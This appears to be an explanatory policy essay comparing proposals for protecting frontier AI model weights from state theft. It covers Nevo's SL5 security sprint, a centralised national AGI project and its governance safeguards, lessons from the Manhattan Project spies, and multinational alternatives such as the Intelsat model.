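
### Nevo's plan for a security sprint

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of how to protect model weights, has proposed a much larger effort. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that companies will not spend enough on security by themselves, because a company bears only part of the harm a theft does to the country and falls behind its competitors if it spends heavily on security and they don't.

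The programme aims to have the tools for SL5, the highest security level on RAND's scale, ready before anyone needs them. Companies would not have to use the tools immediately, so the programme itself shouldn't slow their research.

| Area | NSPM-11 | Nevo's sprint |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Companies volunteer | The government could later require it, reward it or leave it voluntary |
| Vetting | The government may assist | Federal agencies design the screening, possibly with exceptions to employment law |
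| Attack exercises | Joint exercises | The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command attack every quarter, using unknown software flaws, break-ins and insiders' logins |
| Hardware | General help with joint research | The government shares anti-tampering technology and pays for new designs |
| Secure sites | Officials plan facilities for government use | Officials study the idea, build small prototypes and then full-scale sites |

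The full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as contractors run the national laboratories.

The first prototypes would only run models, not train them. In an emergency, they could also house a model that turned out to be dangerous after its developer had trained it. How much this would help depends on how soon the developer moves the model there. As an invented example, suppose thieves have a 2% chance each month of stealing the weights from the company and a 0.2% chance at the secure site. Over two years at the company, the chance of theft is 1 − 0.98^24, or about 38%. If the company moves the only copy after six months, the chance over the same two years falls to about 15%, and 11 of those 15 percentage points come from the six months before the move.

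The quarterly attacks are probably the best idea in the plan. Companies' ratings on RAND's scale are mostly outsiders' estimates, and a real attempt to steal the weights by people with state-level skills would be much better evidence of their security. It would also be cheap compared with a new data centre, and the government could start at once with any company that agreed.

### The case for a single national project

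Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, doubt that today's companies can become secure enough. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, April 2025) describes how a government-backed project to build superintelligence might work. Before publishing it, they spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including staff at AI companies, intelligence officers, former special forces soldiers and builders of data centres.

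They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Chinese spies could watch a company approach superintelligence, copy what they needed, quietly sabotage its remaining work and hand the results to a Chinese company to finish. American agencies can't legally spy on American companies, so the Chinese government might learn of a breakthrough before the American government did.

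Harris and Harris think security has to be part of a data centre's design from the start, because chips and supply chains take years to change. Many important components come from China. They also want the project to work closely with American spies, who would try to disrupt similar projects abroad. To stop one person or group from misusing the resulting AI, they propose rules like those for ordering a nuclear strike, and a way of eventually sharing the benefits with the public.

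The claim about China has the weakest support. The evidence comes largely from unnamed people, and some passages are blacked out. Foreign states are clearly trying to steal from these companies and have sometimes succeeded, but that doesn't show that spies are inside all of them. One former OpenAI researcher also said that executives knew about the danger and didn't care, because they expected a light penalty at most. If that is right, larger penalties might work without a national project.

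Much of the case for a central project is an argument for better security wherever the models are kept. Harris and Harris accept that the government could take many of their recommended steps without launching a project. They also leave open whether anyone could control a superintelligence, which a secure building would not resolve.

### Seven safety features

If the government centralised the work, it would have to decide who could stop it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven safety features for such a project but takes no position on whether to centralise.

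| Feature | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting upwards | Technical teams report at regular intervals, after large increases in computing and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability |
| Pauses | Staff or leaders can call an emergency halt, and each new stage needs a positive case that it is safe |
| A board | Technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, approve or refuse important steps such as training a new model |
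| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors check the project's managers, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe |
| A geopolitics division | Specialists follow foreign projects and plan for crises such as a theft of the weights |
| A verification project | Engineers develop ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI |
| A plan for automated research | The board limits what AI researchers can do without people |

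The reporting rules are meant to get bad news to the top quickly. They are based partly on CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could also raise an anonymous formal objection through a representative, and the project would have to resolve it.

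Something like this might have led OpenAI's executives to act on what their staff saw in May. The emergency halt would also give staff more power than they have at most companies, where they can only ask executives to stop.

The board would be stronger than the committees in the White House accord, because Congress would give it the power to say no. It might still find that power hard to use. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but they had to take him back within days. A national project's board would face a president who had promised to beat China, and it would have to argue in secret. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants leaders to keep the option of giving up the race if the evidence shows that they can't build AGI safely. They would be more likely to do so if they had agreed in advance on what evidence would be enough.

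### The spies in the Manhattan Project

People who want a central AI project often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. At its peak it employed about 125,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, insisted that people be told only what their jobs required. He made a partial exception at Los Alamos, where the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded him that the scientists had to discuss the whole design to finish it.

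At least three people at Los Alamos gave secrets to the Soviet Union anyway.

| Spy | Position | How he came to spy | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | German-born physicist in the British team | He volunteered in Britain in 1941 | He confessed in 1950 and served nine years in prison |
| Theodore Hall | American physicist, aged 18 on arrival | He volunteered at 19, while on leave in New York | The FBI questioned him, but prosecutors never charged him |
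| David Greenglass | Army machinist | His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him through his wife | He confessed in 1950 and served almost ten years |

Each spy got past a different control. The Americans had relied on Britain's vetting of Fuchs, who had been a communist in Germany. Hall decided to spy only after he had started work, so screening before he was hired could not have caught him. Greenglass was not a scientist and knew only part of the design, but he made components for it and could draw them.

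Fuchs and Hall didn't know about each other, so Soviet scientists could compare two independent accounts of the same bomb and rule out a trick. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, and American investigators identified the spies only around that time or later. Historians usually estimate that the spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

Defenders of a central project can fairly say that three spies among so many people is a low rate. The Manhattan Project also kept its main secrets from Germany, the enemy that worried officials most. Security officers watched suspected communists but were less alert to the Soviet Union, then an ally.

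A stolen AI model would be usable sooner than the stolen bomb design was. After receiving the design, the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium, which took years. Someone who stole a model's weights would need only enough chips to run it. Stolen training methods are more like the bomb design, because the thief still has to build something large.

### Would one project be easier to guard?

The most careful comparison of one project with several is a 2024 Forethought paper by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and possibly fewer models to protect. It would also have more money than any one company and access to the government's best security.

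But a central project would be a more tempting target. China might attack it harder than it would attack any one of several companies, and start earlier, before the defences were ready. If the project became larger than all the companies it replaced, it could also have more staff and buildings for spies to exploit.

Some invented figures illustrate the disagreement. Suppose four companies have comparable models, and each has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one company loses them is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. A single project would be safer if its own chance were below 34%, so it could be three times as likely as each company to lose its weights and still be slightly safer than the four companies together.

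The result changes if only one company has a model worth a major operation to steal. The chance of losing that model is 10%, so a single project would lower the risk only if its own chance of losing the model were smaller. Merging the companies therefore does the most to prevent theft when several of them have models that would be dangerous if stolen.

Forethought also concludes that strong central security would keep out criminals and weaker states, which would lack the skill to break in however much they wanted to. It would do less against China, which has the skill to act on a stronger motive. A central project would therefore probably do more to stop a dangerous model from spreading widely than to preserve an American lead.

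The Manhattan Project offers some support for the worry about early attacks. In 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. If the leading AI researchers all moved to one government site and stopped publishing, other governments would not need spies to notice.

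Harris and Harris would presumably reply that China is already trying hard to attack the companies, so a central project would provoke little extra effort. Supporters can also point to better facilities, though AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that an AI Manhattan Project would probably need more security than most of the sealed rooms agencies use for intelligence work.

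Hadshar and Davidson answer that the government could demand the same security from several companies, or provide it to them. They also doubt that a single project would do much to slow the race. The American companies would stop racing each other, but China might speed up in response. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it harder to pause when a pause mattered most. They tentatively think centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power, but that nobody should be confident either way.

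### Private investors or several governments?

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, prefers to keep AGI development in companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that people and governments worldwide should be able to buy shares in these companies, while the host country sets the safety rules. This would use existing laws and institutions, which matters if AGI arrives soon. It would also give people in other countries a share of the profits, and so less reason to fear or sabotage the work.

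Wider ownership wouldn't necessarily create more copies to guard, because shareholders wouldn't receive the weights. But it wouldn't add security. A foreign government that owned 2% of a company would still gain from stealing the model, because a stolen copy would give it abilities that dividends wouldn't. Bostrom's plan would therefore also need something like Nevo's sprint. Under the plan, poorer people would also own few shares.

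*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) describes a project that several governments would own. Intelsat was an international organisation that built a worldwide satellite network from 1964. The United States started with about 61% of the votes, and its share fell as more than 100 countries joined. MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat is a better model for AGI than the Manhattan Project, because most uses of AGI will be commercial. America's allies would get a share of the benefits and some say in decisions, while America would still have the largest vote.

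Partner countries could also watch each other. A president who wanted to use the model secretly against domestic opponents would have to hide that use from foreign engineers and officials on site, who would not be there in a purely national project.

The drawback is that each partner depends on the others' vetting, as the Americans found with Fuchs. Suppose five governments each send 40 people to work with the weights. If four of them screen well enough that 1 in 10,000 of their people betrays the project each year, but the rate for the fifth is 1 in 1,000, the fifth government's 40 people account for about 71% of the expected betrayals. Partners would need a common vetting standard, and each would need the right to refuse another's candidate. This was less of a problem for Intelsat, because a spy couldn't copy its satellites.

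### The facts that divide these authors

These authors value some things differently, but much of their disagreement is about facts.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Are foreign states already trying as hard as they can to rob the leading companies? | A central project would attract few extra attacks | It might bring on stronger attacks before it was ready |
| Can companies reach SL5 with government help? | The government can guard them where they are | The most dangerous models need new sites under state control |
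| Do several companies have models that would be dangerous if stolen? | Merging them removes several targets | Merging them protects little beyond the leading company's model |
| Would China speed up if America centralised? | The American lead might not grow | America might gain time to be careful |
| Would a powerful government project go on obeying its board and Congress? | Its benefits might be worth the risk | Private or multinational control looks safer |

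Intelligence agencies probably have some of the relevant information about foreign attacks, and could share it with the companies' security staff and with Congress. Whether a company can reach SL5 is the easiest question to test. If the NSA's best people attacked a willing company every quarter and the government helped fix whatever they found, a year or two of results would show whether the company was getting close to SL5. Nobody can test in advance whether a central project would obey its overseers, and Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a plan that comes close to reassuring them.
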